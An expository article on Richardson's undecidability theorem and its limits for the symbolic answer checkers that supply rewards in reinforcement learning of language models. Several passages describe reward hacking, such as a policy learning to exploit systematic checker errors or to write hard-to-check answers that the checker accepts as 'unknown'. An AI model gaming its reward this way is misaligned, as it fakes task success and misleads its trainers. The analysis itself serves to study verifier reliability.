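# Undecidability of expression equivalence and the limits of symbolic math answer checkers

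## What does a mathematical answer checker do, and what would make it perfect?

A mathematical answer checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a stored reference answer. Such programs now do much of the marking in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to make attempts like those that scored higher. Checkers appeal mainly because they can supply this reward for mathematics problems without a human marker.

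*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, developers had mostly scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network trained on examples of human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. DeepSeek-AI (2025) took the same approach in *DeepSeek-R1*, arguing that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means that the model learns to score well without getting better at the task.

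A short program with fixed rules looks harder to fool, but whether it is depends on what it does with an answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, observes that people rarely examine these checkers, although they also produce the accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks.

### One training step

Suppose a problem asks for the area under the line y = x between x = 0 and x = 1, and the reference answer is 1/2. The model in training, called the policy, writes several solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 solutions for each of 32 problems, or 512 solutions per step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier related paper, drew 64 per problem.

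Four example solutions end in 1/2, 0.5, 2/4 and 0.49. The last solution used fifty strips to estimate the area and added up the rectangles under the line, which gives exactly 0.49, but it left out the slivers between the rectangles and the line.

The checker first extracts the final answer from each solution. DeepSeek-AI required the model to put the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, *Tulu 3* took the final number in the response. The checker then normalises the answer by removing differences that don't affect the mathematics, such as stray spaces, a final full stop, and the dollar signs that mark formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0.

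The checker does not examine the reasoning in any of these steps, so a solution that reaches 1/2 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that this is a checker error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. Here, "correct" means only that the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

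The last part of the step turns rewards into a change in the policy. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It measures each solution against the others in its group. If the G solutions to a problem earn rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of solution i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation.

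Every token (word or fragment of a word) in a solution gets that solution's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in solutions with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with negative advantage. GRPO also clips the update to keep one step from changing the policy too much, and many set-ups add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

The four answers show how much the reward depends on the method of comparison. The table gives reward and advantage under three methods: letter-by-letter comparison, exact arithmetic on fractions, and a numerical test that treats two values as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance of 0.02.

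| Final answer | Same string? | Same fraction? | Within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (0) |
| 0.5 | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (0) |
| 2/4 | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (0) |
| 0.49 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.73) | 1 (0) |

If the checker compares answers as exact fractions, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.25/0.433 ≈ 0.58 and the wrong one gets −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73. (Software that computes the standard deviation with a divisor of three instead of four would give 0.5 and −1.5, which doesn't affect what follows.) String comparison pushes the policy away from 0.5 and 2/4 just as strongly as from 0.49.

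With a tolerance of 0.02, the checker accepts all four answers, so their rewards are identical and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero. Training therefore neither penalizes nor reinforces the wrong answer. If the checker instead accepts only k of G answers, each accepted answer has advantage √((G − k)/k), so a single accepted answer among sixteen gets √15 ≈ 3.87. A wrongly accepted answer therefore gets the largest advantage on problems the policy rarely solves correctly.

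Some training set-ups discard groups in which every answer receives the same reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if the equivalence test accepts at least one answer and rejects at least one. The checker's mistakes then affect which problems the policy trains on, as well as which answers earn a reward.

### Expressions and what they denote

The expressions 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 all stand for the same number. An expression is a piece of notation. SymPy, a free Python library for symbolic mathematics that several checkers rely on, stores each expression as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or symbols at the ends. The answer to a mathematics problem is nearly always the number or function that an expression stands for, not the expression itself.

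Two expressions are equivalent if they denote the same number or, where they contain variables, the same function on a stated domain. For example, (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 agree everywhere except at x = 1, where the quotient is undefined, so they are equivalent for x > 1 but not over all real numbers.

String comparison checks only whether two answers are written the same way, so it can reject a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. A longer list of accepted forms would not fix this, because 1/3 can be written as n/(3n) for every positive integer n.

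Comparing trees instead of strings can still miss equivalent expressions. SymPy's double equals sign tests whether two expressions have identical form, and the guide *Gotchas and Pitfalls* warns that it returns False for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. The guide recommends subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying, which gives 0 for this pair. Simplifying sin 2x − 2 sin x cos x also gives 0. Subtraction turns the comparison into what mathematicians call the zero problem, because A and B are equivalent exactly when A − B equals zero everywhere on the domain.

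*AutoVerifier* (2026) notes that the equivalence of answers can also depend on implicit assumptions. If a problem asks for three decimal places, a teacher would want 0.333 for 1/3, even though the two numbers differ. Algebra can't settle such cases, which are probably common in practice, because they depend on what the question meant. The zero problem is difficult even when everyone agrees on the meaning.

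### Two kinds of error, and two virtues

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as 0.49 for 1/2. A false negative is a right answer that it rejects, such as 2/4 under string comparison. Cai and colleagues write R* for the reward an answer deserves and R̃ for the reward the checker actually returns, and define the two error rates as

$$\rho_0 = P(\tilde R = 1 \mid R^* = 0), \qquad \rho_1 = P(\tilde R = 0 \mid R^* = 1)$$

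The false positive rate ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate ρ₁ is the share of right answers that it rejects. The expected reward is therefore ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R*. If, for example, the false positive rate is 2% and the false negative rate is 10%, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.02. The difference is 0.88, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so the signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

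That calculation assumes that errors occur at random, regardless of what the answer looks like, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A rule-based checker is mostly deterministic, so if it accepts 0.49 at one step, it will accept 0.49 at every later step. An average error rate does not separate the two kinds of error that Gupta and Joshi distinguish: random errors, which a policy cannot learn to trigger, and systematic errors, which it can learn to trigger because they depend on some property of the response.

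In terms borrowed from logic, a checker is sound if it accepts only answers equivalent to the reference answer, and complete if it accepts all such answers. A checker that accepts only the exact string "1/2" is sound for the area problem. The test with tolerance 0.02 is complete for numerals because it accepts every correctly read numeral for one half, but it is unsound because it also accepts 0.49.

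Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every answer is sound and one that accepts every answer is complete. Normalisation can make a checker unsound before the comparison starts. For example, a rule that deletes commas so that 1,000 is read as 1000 would also turn the list "1,2" into the number 12.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A perfect checker would be sound and complete, and it would always finish. Such a checker can exist only if the equivalence of the expressions it compares is decidable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. For example, a program can decide whether two fractions of whole numbers are equal by cross-multiplying, so 1/2 equals 2/4 because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2.

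Decidability is a property of a class of cases, not of a single case. For any one pair of expressions, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right verdict. The hard part is finding a single program that works for every pair in the class. Fixing the reference answer does not remove this difficulty, because the policy can still submit infinitely many different expressions.

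A question is semi-decidable if some program halts with "yes" on exactly the cases where the answer is yes, and may run forever on the others. Whether two numbers differ is semi-decidable if each is given as a program that computes it to any requested accuracy. A checker can compute both to ten digits with guaranteed error bounds, then to twenty, then to forty, and so on. If the numbers differ, the error bounds eventually stop overlapping, so the search halts and the checker can reject the answer. If they are equal, the search runs forever without confirming the answer, because numbers that agree to a billion digits may still differ in a later one.

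Checkers used in training need a time limit because a search may never end. Xin's audit of four checkers allowed five seconds per comparison, to match the documented time limit for symbolic comparison. Such a limit can also stop a procedure that would have halted, since a decidable question may still take far longer than five seconds.

### The verdict "unknown"

A program's designers must decide what it returns when it runs out of time or methods. Some software returns a third verdict in this case. According to SymPy's *Development Tips*, the method that tests whether an expression equals zero returns False if the expression cannot be zero, and None if the method cannot decide.

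A checker can fail to return a verdict because the mathematics is hard, but it can also crash on notation that it cannot parse. Xin counts all such failures separately from rejections and defines coverage as the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict. If these failures counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero. Counting them separately also helps show why a checker fails. One SymPy-based checker in the audit accepted every rewritten correct answer that it judged, and all its failures on correct answers were parsing failures.

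The reward in RLVR, though, is usually 1 or 0, so someone has to decide whether "unknown" counts as correct or incorrect. Rejecting these answers preserves soundness, provided that the checker's "yes" verdicts are reliable, but it gives up completeness, because the policy loses reward for some right answers, perhaps those in elegant forms that the software handles badly. Accepting them preserves completeness, provided that the "no" verdicts are reliable, but it rewards any wrong answer too obscure for the software to compare.

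In theory, counting "unknown" as acceptance is worse for training than counting it as rejection, because the policy can then earn reward just by writing answers that are hard to check. A policy gets no reward for a correct answer that the checker rejects, but it can learn to write that answer more plainly. A designer could also drop undecided answers from the group and compute the mean and standard deviation from the rest, but this loses training data wherever the answers are complicated.

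Cross-multiplication always determines whether two fractions are equal. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can correctly decide equality for every pair of expressions built from a few familiar functions. Any checker that handles all such expressions must therefore sometimes return a wrong verdict or none. His proof doesn't establish which kind of mistake a checker has to make on the difficult pairs, or whether a language model solving ordinary problems would ever write one down. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives, and it can only amplify answers that the policy samples. The remaining questions are which of a checker's errors are mathematically unavoidable and which of those a policy can exploit.

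## What did Richardson prove about deciding equality?

Daniel Richardson published his theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1968, while programmers were building the first general computer algebra systems. Such systems constantly need to know whether an expression is zero, and this can be hard to see. Moses (1971), in *Algebraic Simplification*, a survey by one of the designers of the system Macsyma, offers two identities that many people would miss:

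$$(\sqrt[3]{2}+\sqrt[3]{4})^3-6(\sqrt[3]{2}+\sqrt[3]{4})-6=0, \qquad \log\tan\left(\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac{\pi}{4}\right)-\sinh^{-1}\tan x=0$$

The left-hand one follows from multiplying out the cube. The other holds for x between −π/2 and π/2, and showing this takes some knowledge of hyperbolic functions. A designer would prefer a single method that handles every such case. Moses describes two kinds of simplifier that would work. One turns every expression equivalent to 0 into 0. The other, which is more ambitious, reduces all equivalent expressions to the same canonical form. Either would give a perfect equality test, but Richardson showed that neither is possible for a fairly modest class of expressions.

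### The statement

Richardson's class, call it E, contains every expression that can be built from the rational numbers, the constants π and ln 2, the variable x, and the functions eˣ and sin x by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. For example, sin(πx² − 3) · e^(x sin x) + 1/2 belongs to E. The class has no division, so each of its expressions denotes a function defined for every real x. Two expressions in E therefore can't differ only in where they are defined, as (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 do at x = 1.

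The theorem has two parts that matter for equality:

- No program can decide, for every A in E, whether A(x) ≥ 0 for all real x.
- If the class also contains the absolute value function |x|, no program can decide, for every A in the enlarged class, whether A(x) = 0 for all real x.

The second part is the zero problem. Laczkovich (2025), in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, phrases the first part as whether a function is positive anywhere, which is the same question with the sign of A reversed. He adds that no program can decide whether a function in E has a real root.

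If equality is undecidable for one class of expressions, it is also undecidable for any larger class that contains it, because a program that handled the larger class would handle the smaller one too. Richardson's theorem therefore also applies to languages that add division, logarithms or integrals to his class. For the same reason, proving the theorem for fewer functions strengthens it, and several mathematicians have done so.

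### From halting programs to equations

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone with a perfect equality test could use it to solve a problem already known to be undecidable.

That other problem is ultimately the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all cases. Programs can be numbered, so if such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program number x does not halt on input x. But H has a number too, and when run on that number, H would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction.

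Diophantine equations connect programs to algebra. They are polynomial equations with integer coefficients whose unknowns must be integers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while 2x = 3 has none. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. This became known as his tenth problem.

Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, explains the negative answer using listable sets. A set of integers is listable if some program, left running forever, prints exactly its members. If all programs are numbered, the numbers of those that halt form a listable set. A program can list them in rounds. In round n, it runs each of programs 1 to n for n steps and prints the numbers of those that finish. The number of every program that halts eventually appears, but a number's absence so far doesn't show that its program will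 never halt.

In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that every listable set comes from a polynomial. For the set of halting programs, this gives one fixed polynomial p(t, x₁, …, xₙ) with integer coefficients such that

$$p(a,x_1,\dots,x_n)=0 \text{ has an integer solution exactly when program } a \text{ halts.}$$

A method for deciding which of these equations have solutions would therefore decide which programs halt, so no such method exists. Richardson had only an earlier, weaker version of this result, but the rest of the proof is easier to follow from the modern one.

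### Forcing real variables towards integers

The next step replaces the question about integers with one about real numbers. It uses the function sin(πx), which is zero exactly when x is an integer, to distinguish integers from other real numbers. A polynomial alone is not enough, because an equation such as 2x = 3 has a real solution but no integer solution, and because Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides whether a polynomial is nonnegative for all real values of its variables.

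Even very short trigonometric expressions can encode facts about whole numbers. Laczkovich gives the example 2 + cos x + cos x², which is zero only if both cosines equal −1. Then x and x² must both be odd multiples of π, which requires π = (2n + 1)/(2k + 1)² for some integers n and k. This is impossible because π is irrational, so the function has no root. A program that correctly reports "no root" has in effect established that π is not a fraction of this form.

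To encode an arbitrary Diophantine equation, Poonen uses the function

$$L_a(x_1,\dots,x_n)=-2+4\,p(a,x_1,\dots,x_n)^2+G(a,x_1,\dots,x_n)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sin^2(\pi x_i)$$

where G is a positive weight. If the equation has an integer solution, both p and all the sines vanish there, and the function equals −2. If it has no integer solution, then p is a nonzero integer at every integer point, so 4p² is at least 4 and the function is at least 2. Between integer points p may well be zero, but there the sine terms are positive, and a large enough G keeps the total above 1.

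The equation 2x = a is small enough to check by hand. It has an integer solution exactly when a is even. With p = 2x − a and a constant weight of 20, the function becomes

$$L_a(x)=-2+4(2x-a)^2+20\sin^2(\pi x)$$

| x | L₃(x): 2x = 3, no solution | L₄(x): 2x = 4, solution x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.25 | 9 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 22 |
| 1.75 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |

At x = 1.5, the real solution of 2x = 3, the polynomial part of L₃ is −2, but the sine term adds 20. The minimum value of L₃ is about 1.70, which it reaches just to the right of x = 1 and just to the left of x = 2.

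A few table entries can't rule out a negative value elsewhere, but a short estimate can. Let a be odd, and let d be the distance from x to the nearest integer m, so that d is at most 1/2. Since 2m − a is odd, its size is at least 1, and moving from m to x changes it by 2d, so |2x − a| ≥ 1 − 2d. Also sin(πd) ≥ 2d, because the sine curve lies above the straight line from its zero to its peak. Hence

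$$L_a(x)\ge -2+4(1-2d)^2+80d^2=2-16d+96d^2\ge \tfrac{4}{3}$$

with the smallest value of the quadratic at d = 1/12. So L_a is nonnegative everywhere if a is odd, and equals −2 at x = a/2 if a is even.

Parity can be checked without sines, but the same construction works for the polynomial that encodes the halting problem, except that the weight can no longer be constant. The equation x² − 2y² = 3 shows why. It has no integer solutions, since x would have to be odd, so x² would leave remainder 1 on division by 8 and 2y² would have to leave remainder 6, but twice a square leaves only 0 or 2. However, x = 99 and y = 70 give x² − 2y² = 1, and increasing x to about 99.0101 brings the value to exactly 3. Because this x is so close to an integer, 20 sin²(πx) is only about 0.02, and the function is about −1.98 even though the equation has no integer solution.

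Letting the weight grow with the speed at which p can change solves this problem. If M is an upper bound on that speed between a point and the nearest integer point, the estimate above holds for any weight greater than 3M². (For 2x − a the speed is 2, so any weight above 12 would have worked.) The derivatives of a polynomial are also polynomials, so G can be a polynomial in the same variables, which keeps L_a within the permitted operations.

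### From many variables to one

The polynomial for the halting problem has several unknowns, but Richardson's theorem concerns functions of a single variable. The proof therefore needs a curve through n-dimensional space that passes as close as one likes to every point. Poonen gives one that Jan Denef and Leonard Lipshitz used, a simpler version of Richardson's own:

$$h(x)=(x\sin x,\ x\sin x^3,\ \dots,\ x\sin x^{2n-1})$$

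In the case of two coordinates, suppose the curve should come close to the point (u, v). Since x sin x swings between roughly −x and x, it equals u at arbitrarily large values of x. Starting from a very large such value, moving x by about 2π/(3x²) takes x³ through a full period of the sine, so x sin x³ sweeps from about −x to about x and passes through v on the way. Meanwhile, x sin x barely moves. At x = 100, the required shift is about 0.0002, which changes x sin x by at most about 0.02, and the change shrinks as x grows. Additional coordinates work the same way, because sin x⁵ oscillates much faster than sin x³.

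Now substitute the curve into L_a and call the result A_a:

$$A_a(x)=L_a(x\sin x,\ x\sin x^3,\ \dots,\ x\sin x^{2n-1})$$

If program a never halts, L_a is greater than 1 everywhere, and so is A_a. If program a halts, L_a equals −2 at some integer point. Because L_a is continuous, it stays below −1 in a small region around that point. The curve enters that region, so A_a is negative for some x. A program that could decide whether A_a is nonnegative everywhere would therefore decide whether program a halts. This proves the first part of the theorem.

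The result about roots takes little extra work. L_a takes large positive values at points whose coordinates lie halfway between integers, whether or not program a halts. If the program halts, A_a has both positive and negative values, so it must cross zero. If the program never halts, A_a stays above 1 and has no root.

### From sign to equality

The absolute value turns a question about sign into one about equality. Where A is nonnegative, |A| − A is 0, and where A is negative, it is −2A, which is positive. So |A| − A is zero everywhere exactly when A is nonnegative everywhere. No program can decide the second condition for every A, so no program can decide the first.

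In the small example, L₃ and |L₃| are the same function, but L₄ and |L₄| differ, though only within about 0.1 of x = 2. At x = 2, L₄ is −2 and |L₄| is 2.

Poonen applies the result to automatic homework graders, which sometimes need to decide whether two expressions define the same function. If the reference answer were A_a and the submission were |A_a|, a grader that was correct for every value of a could be used to determine which programs halt.

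Richardson's paper uses the absolute value for another result, about integration. Poonen gives a version of it based on the function

$$\sigma(u)=\tfrac12\big(|u|-|u-1|+1\big)$$

which is 0 for u ≤ 0, rises in a straight line, and is 1 for u ≥ 1. Consider the antiderivative of σ(−A_a(x)) · e^(x²). If program a never halts, the integrand is zero and any constant will do. If it halts, then A_a is below −1 on some interval, where the integrand is simply e^(x²), and Joseph Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that this has no antiderivative among the elementary functions. So no program can decide whether an expression in the enlarged class has an elementary antiderivative. A calculus problem whose correct answer is "no closed form exists" can thus be undecidable even before anyone compares two formulas.

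### Why the original class contained exponentials

None of the steps so far used eˣ or ln 2. They belong to the 1968 theorem because of its date. Hilbert's tenth problem was still open, and the best available result was the one that Davis, Putnam and Robinson published in 1961. It concerned exponential Diophantine equations, in which an unknown may also appear as an exponent. They found a polynomial P for which no program can decide, given y, whether

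$$P(y,x_1,\dots,x_n,2^{x_1},\dots,2^{x_n})=0$$

has a solution in positive integers.

Richardson needed the function 2ˣ to carry such an equation over to the real numbers. It equals e^(x ln 2), so a class with eˣ, ln 2 and composition contains it. The class includes π so that it contains sin(πx). The restriction to positive integers is no obstacle because every nonnegative integer is a sum of four squares, so one can replace each unknown with 1 plus the squares of four new ones. The need for 2ˣ made the original argument a little more involved than the modern one, as Poonen notes, but it had the same structure.

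Matiyasevich's proof made the exponentials unnecessary, because ordinary polynomials were now enough. B. F. Caviness, whose 1970 paper *On Canonical Forms and Simplification* brought Richardson's ideas into computer algebra, observed that one could drop both eˣ and ln 2, leaving expressions built from whole numbers, π, x and sin x. Paul Wang proved in 1974 that even for this smaller class, it is undecidable whether a function has a real root, and also whether it has a positive value.

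Wang also extended the result to improper integrals. In Poonen's notation, adapted to the function A_a above, the question is whether

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{(x^2+1)\,A_a(x)^2}$$

converges. If program a never halts, A_a is always greater than 1, so the integrand is smaller than 1/(x² + 1) and the integral is at most π. If the program halts, A_a has a root r, and near r the integrand grows at least as fast as a constant multiple of 1/(x − r)², which makes the integral infinite. The usual instruction to "evaluate the integral or show that it diverges" therefore has no general algorithm either.

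π was the next to go. Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, proved that both questions remain undecidable for functions that one can build by addition, subtraction and multiplication alone from

$$\text{the integers},\quad x,\quad \sin x^n,\quad \sin(x\sin x^n)\qquad(n=1,2,3,\dots)$$

Although the proof relies heavily on sin(πx), it is plausible that π can be dispensed with, since π is the only zero of the sine between 3 and 4 and an expression can single it out without containing the symbol. Laczkovich's class also allows one sine inside another but no deeper nesting. As of 2025, it was still the smallest class for which anyone had proved the result. Laczkovich argues that it is close to the limit, because some of the same questions become decidable without the nested sines, though in certain cases this assumes an unproved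 conjecture in number theory.

Equality is undecidable even for expressions built from integer coefficients, powers of x and sines, with one pair of absolute value bars around the whole expression. Problem-setters therefore can't make equality decidable for an answer checker just by avoiding unusual combinations of exponentials and logarithms.

### The objection to the absolute value

Corless, Norman and colleagues (2025) report in *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* that Moses recalled the theorem being somewhat controversial at the time because Richardson had allowed the absolute value among his functions.

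This complaint has some merit. All the functions in the original class E are analytic, meaning that near each point a power series gives their values. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole real line. The absolute value has a corner at 0 and breaks this rule, since |x| and x agree for all positive x and for no negative x. The step from sign to equality depends on this behavior, as L₄ and |L₄| showed. Without the absolute value, Richardson's argument settles the question of sign but not equality. A later paper, *Non-Holonomicity of Sequences Defined via Elementary Functions*, distinguishes the undecidability result from its own subject partly because the functions in that result are built using the absolute value.

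The usual reply is that √(x²) is the same function as |x|, because the square root sign denotes the nonnegative root. For example, √((−3)²) is 3. Allowing square roots therefore allows the absolute value, and the undecidable question can be written as whether √(A²) − A is zero everywhere. A critic could answer that √(x²) has the same corner as |x|, and allow square roots only where the quantity under the sign stays positive. That restores analyticity, but it excludes a good deal of school algebra, including expressions such as √(x² + 2x + 1), which equals |x + 1| over the real numbers, not x + 1.

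The inverse sine offers another way around the objection, without absolute values or square roots. In an abstract titled *Elementary functions*, Laczkovich remarks that whether an elementary function is identically zero is undecidable, at least if arcsin x counts as elementary. The inverse sine could replace the absolute value as follows. The equation arcsin(sin g) = g holds when g lies between −π/2 and π/2 and fails otherwise, because arcsin never returns a value outside that range. Let g = e^(−A), where A is the function A_a from the proof. If program a never halts, A is always greater than 1, so g stays between 0 and 0.37 and the equation holds for every x. If the program halts, A drops below −1 somewhere. There g exceeds e ≈ 2.72, which is more than π/2 ≈ 1.57, and the equation fails. Deciding whether arcsin(sin(e^(−A))) equals e^(−A) for every x is therefore as hard as deciding whether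 a program halts.

So the objection is correct for the original class but much weaker outside it. Whether arcsin(sin x), whose zigzag graph also has corners, counts as an elementary function depends partly on the definition. A checker for math answers must handle such functions either way, because students and language models routinely use square roots, absolute values and inverse sines.

### Constants, and how common the hard cases are

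Richardson's theorem concerns functions of a variable. The difficulty in the proof comes from having to cover every real x. A_a may be negative only at some enormous x, and no program can always determine when to stop searching. The argument doesn't apply to an answer such as √2 + √3 or e^π, because it contains no variable and so there are no values of x to search.

That doesn't make constants easy. Poonen points out that nobody knows an algorithm for deciding, given rational numbers r, s and t, whether

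$$e^{e^r}+e^s+t=0$$

But no one has shown that an algorithm is impossible for such numbers. The obstacle is that mathematicians have not proved enough about them. Richardson later described a procedure for numbers of this general kind. According to *What is a closed-form number?*, whenever the procedure halts, it correctly reports whether the number is zero, and it more or less solves the problem in practice.

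The theorem also doesn't establish how often hard cases occur, only that every program fails on infinitely many pairs of expressions. If a program failed on only finitely many pairs, someone could add the correct verdicts for those pairs as a list of exceptions and get a perfect program, which cannot exist. The failures could still be a tiny share of the pairs that people actually write down. E also contains many easy expressions, such as sin 2x − 2 sin x cos x.

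Some of the hard cases cannot be settled using ZFC, the standard system of axioms for mathematics, assuming that ZFC is consistent and that everything it proves about the integers is true. Poonen explains that, under these assumptions, one could in principle write down a specific Diophantine equation that has no integer solution, although ZFC cannot prove this. Richardson's construction turns this equation into a function A such that A and |A| are equal for every real x, but ZFC cannot prove that they are. Neither a program nor a human marker with unlimited time could prove it without assuming new axioms.

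Such an expression would be an unusual final answer in a worked solution, because it would have to contain a polynomial that encodes the search for a proof in ZFC, with a nested sine in place of every unknown.

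## Which kinds of answers can be compared with certainty?

Richardson's theorem rules out a perfect equality test for one large class of expressions, but most answers to mathematics problems belong to much smaller classes, many of which have an exact test. Some others have a known test that never gives a wrong result, but the proof that it always finishes assumes an unproved conjecture in number theory.

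### Whole numbers, fractions and polynomials

The simplest method is to rewrite both answers in canonical form, so that equivalent expressions become identical, and then compare them symbol by symbol. The canonical form of an integer is ordinary decimal notation without leading zeros, and that of a fraction is lowest terms with a positive denominator. Euclid's algorithm computes the greatest common divisor needed to reduce a fraction. For 12/36 the divisor is 12, and dividing both numbers by it gives 1/3. Terminating and repeating decimals can be converted to fractions and compared the same way.

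A program puts a polynomial in canonical form by multiplying out the brackets, collecting like terms and writing them in a fixed order. Two polynomials that agree for all real values of their variables must have the same coefficients, so comparing canonical forms never misses an equality. This also works when a variable n stands only for whole numbers, because a polynomial in n that is zero for every whole number has only zero coefficients. A program can compare quotients of polynomials by cross-multiplying, but it must check separately where the denominators are zero.

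Expanding a polynomial can take a lot of computation. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)⋯(x₃₀ + y₃₀) fits on one line but has more than a billion terms when multiplied out. Even without variables, starting from 2 and squaring thirty times gives a number with over 300 million digits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes that deciding whether a short computation of this kind produces zero is essentially as hard as testing polynomial equality in general.

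### Testing polynomials at random points

A checker can avoid expansion by substituting random numbers for the variables. Suppose A − B is a polynomial of degree d, where the degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term. The checker picks each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. If A and B are different polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the bound

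$$P(A-B=0 \text{ at the chosen point})\le \frac{d}{|S|}$$

If a checker compares two polynomials of degree 10 at one point chosen at random from a million values, its chance of mistaking different polynomials for equal ones is at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. Testing a second, independently chosen point lowers this bound to one in ten billion.

In one variable, the bound holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so A and B agree on at most d of the sample values. For several variables, let x be one of them and xᵏ its highest power in A − B. The coefficient of xᵏ is a polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by induction on the number of variables it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, substituting the sample values for the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x, which is zero with probability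 at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

The test never rejects a right answer, since equal polynomials agree at every point. The bound on wrong acceptances holds for any pair of polynomials, as long as the checker chooses the points independently of the answer and nobody can predict them. A checker that always used the points 0, 1 and 2 would accept x(x − 1)(x − 2) as equal to 0.

The lemma is about the number of points where the difference is exactly zero, so the checker needs exact arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 significant digits. The expressions (x + 1)(x − 1) and x² differ by 1 everywhere, but at x = 100,000,000 floating-point arithmetic gives 10¹⁶ for both. Rounding can also make equal expressions come out slightly different. With a tolerance, the checker would accept those differences, but it would also accept real ones, such as the difference between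 x and x + 10⁻¹². Python's integers have no fixed length, so a program can compute 61-digit values such as the tenth power of a million exactly. For longer numbers, it can keep only the remainders on division by a large prime. The lemma holds for these remainders too, but the program should choose the prime at random, because a nonzero difference might be divisible by any particular prime.

Two polynomials in one variable of degree at most 10 are equal if they agree at 11 points, so comparing them with certainty takes little computation. With six variables, the same approach takes a grid of 11⁶ points, about 1.8 million. Nobody knows a fast method that works in general without randomness. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* investigates how fast such a method would have to be, even for polynomials of a fixed degree, to imply new results about the minimum size of arithmetic computations.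 Such results are notoriously hard to get, which may help explain why the problem is still open.

### Surds

An algebraic number is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Surds, which are expressions built from whole numbers with square roots, cube roots and so on, are all algebraic. A program can identify a real algebraic number by its minimal polynomial and an isolating interval. The minimal polynomial is the polynomial of lowest degree with rational coefficients and leading coefficient 1 that has the number as a root. The isolating interval contains the number and no other root of that polynomial. Two such numbers are equal exactly when they have the same minimal polynomial and their intervals isolate the same root.

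Take u = √2 + √3 and v = √(5 + 2√6), which look quite different. Squaring u gives

$$u^2=5+2\sqrt6,\qquad (u^2-5)^2=24,\qquad u^4-10u^2+1=0$$

Squaring v also gives 5 + 2√6, so v is a root of the same polynomial. This polynomial can't be factored over the rationals, so it is the minimal polynomial of both numbers. Its four roots are approximately 3.146, 0.318, −0.318 and −3.146. Both u and v lie between 3 and 4, where the polynomial has only one root, so they are equal. The interval is essential because √(5 − 2√6), which equals √3 − √2, has the same minimal polynomial but is about 0.318.

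For a general surd, a program eliminates the root signs one at a time, factors the resulting polynomial, and counts the roots in an interval using Jacques Sturm's method. These procedures always finish, so equality of surds is decidable, and a program can verify the cube-root identity that Moses used as an example. Long sums can still take a lot of computation. For example, the sum of the square roots of the first ten primes has a minimal polynomial of degree 1,024.

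Another way to compare surds is to compute them accurately enough. The number 99 − 70√2 is only about 0.005, but it can't be zero, because

$$(99-70\sqrt2)(99+70\sqrt2)=9801-9800=1$$

For any positive integers a and b, the product (a − b√2)(a + b√2) = a² − 2b² is a nonzero integer, so the absolute value of a − b√2 is at least 1/(a + b√2). Similar bounds are available for all algebraic numbers. Because a nonzero difference between two algebraic numbers cannot be closer to zero than its bound, computing a finite number of digits can prove that they are equal. No such bound is available for numbers in general.

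### Statements about real polynomials

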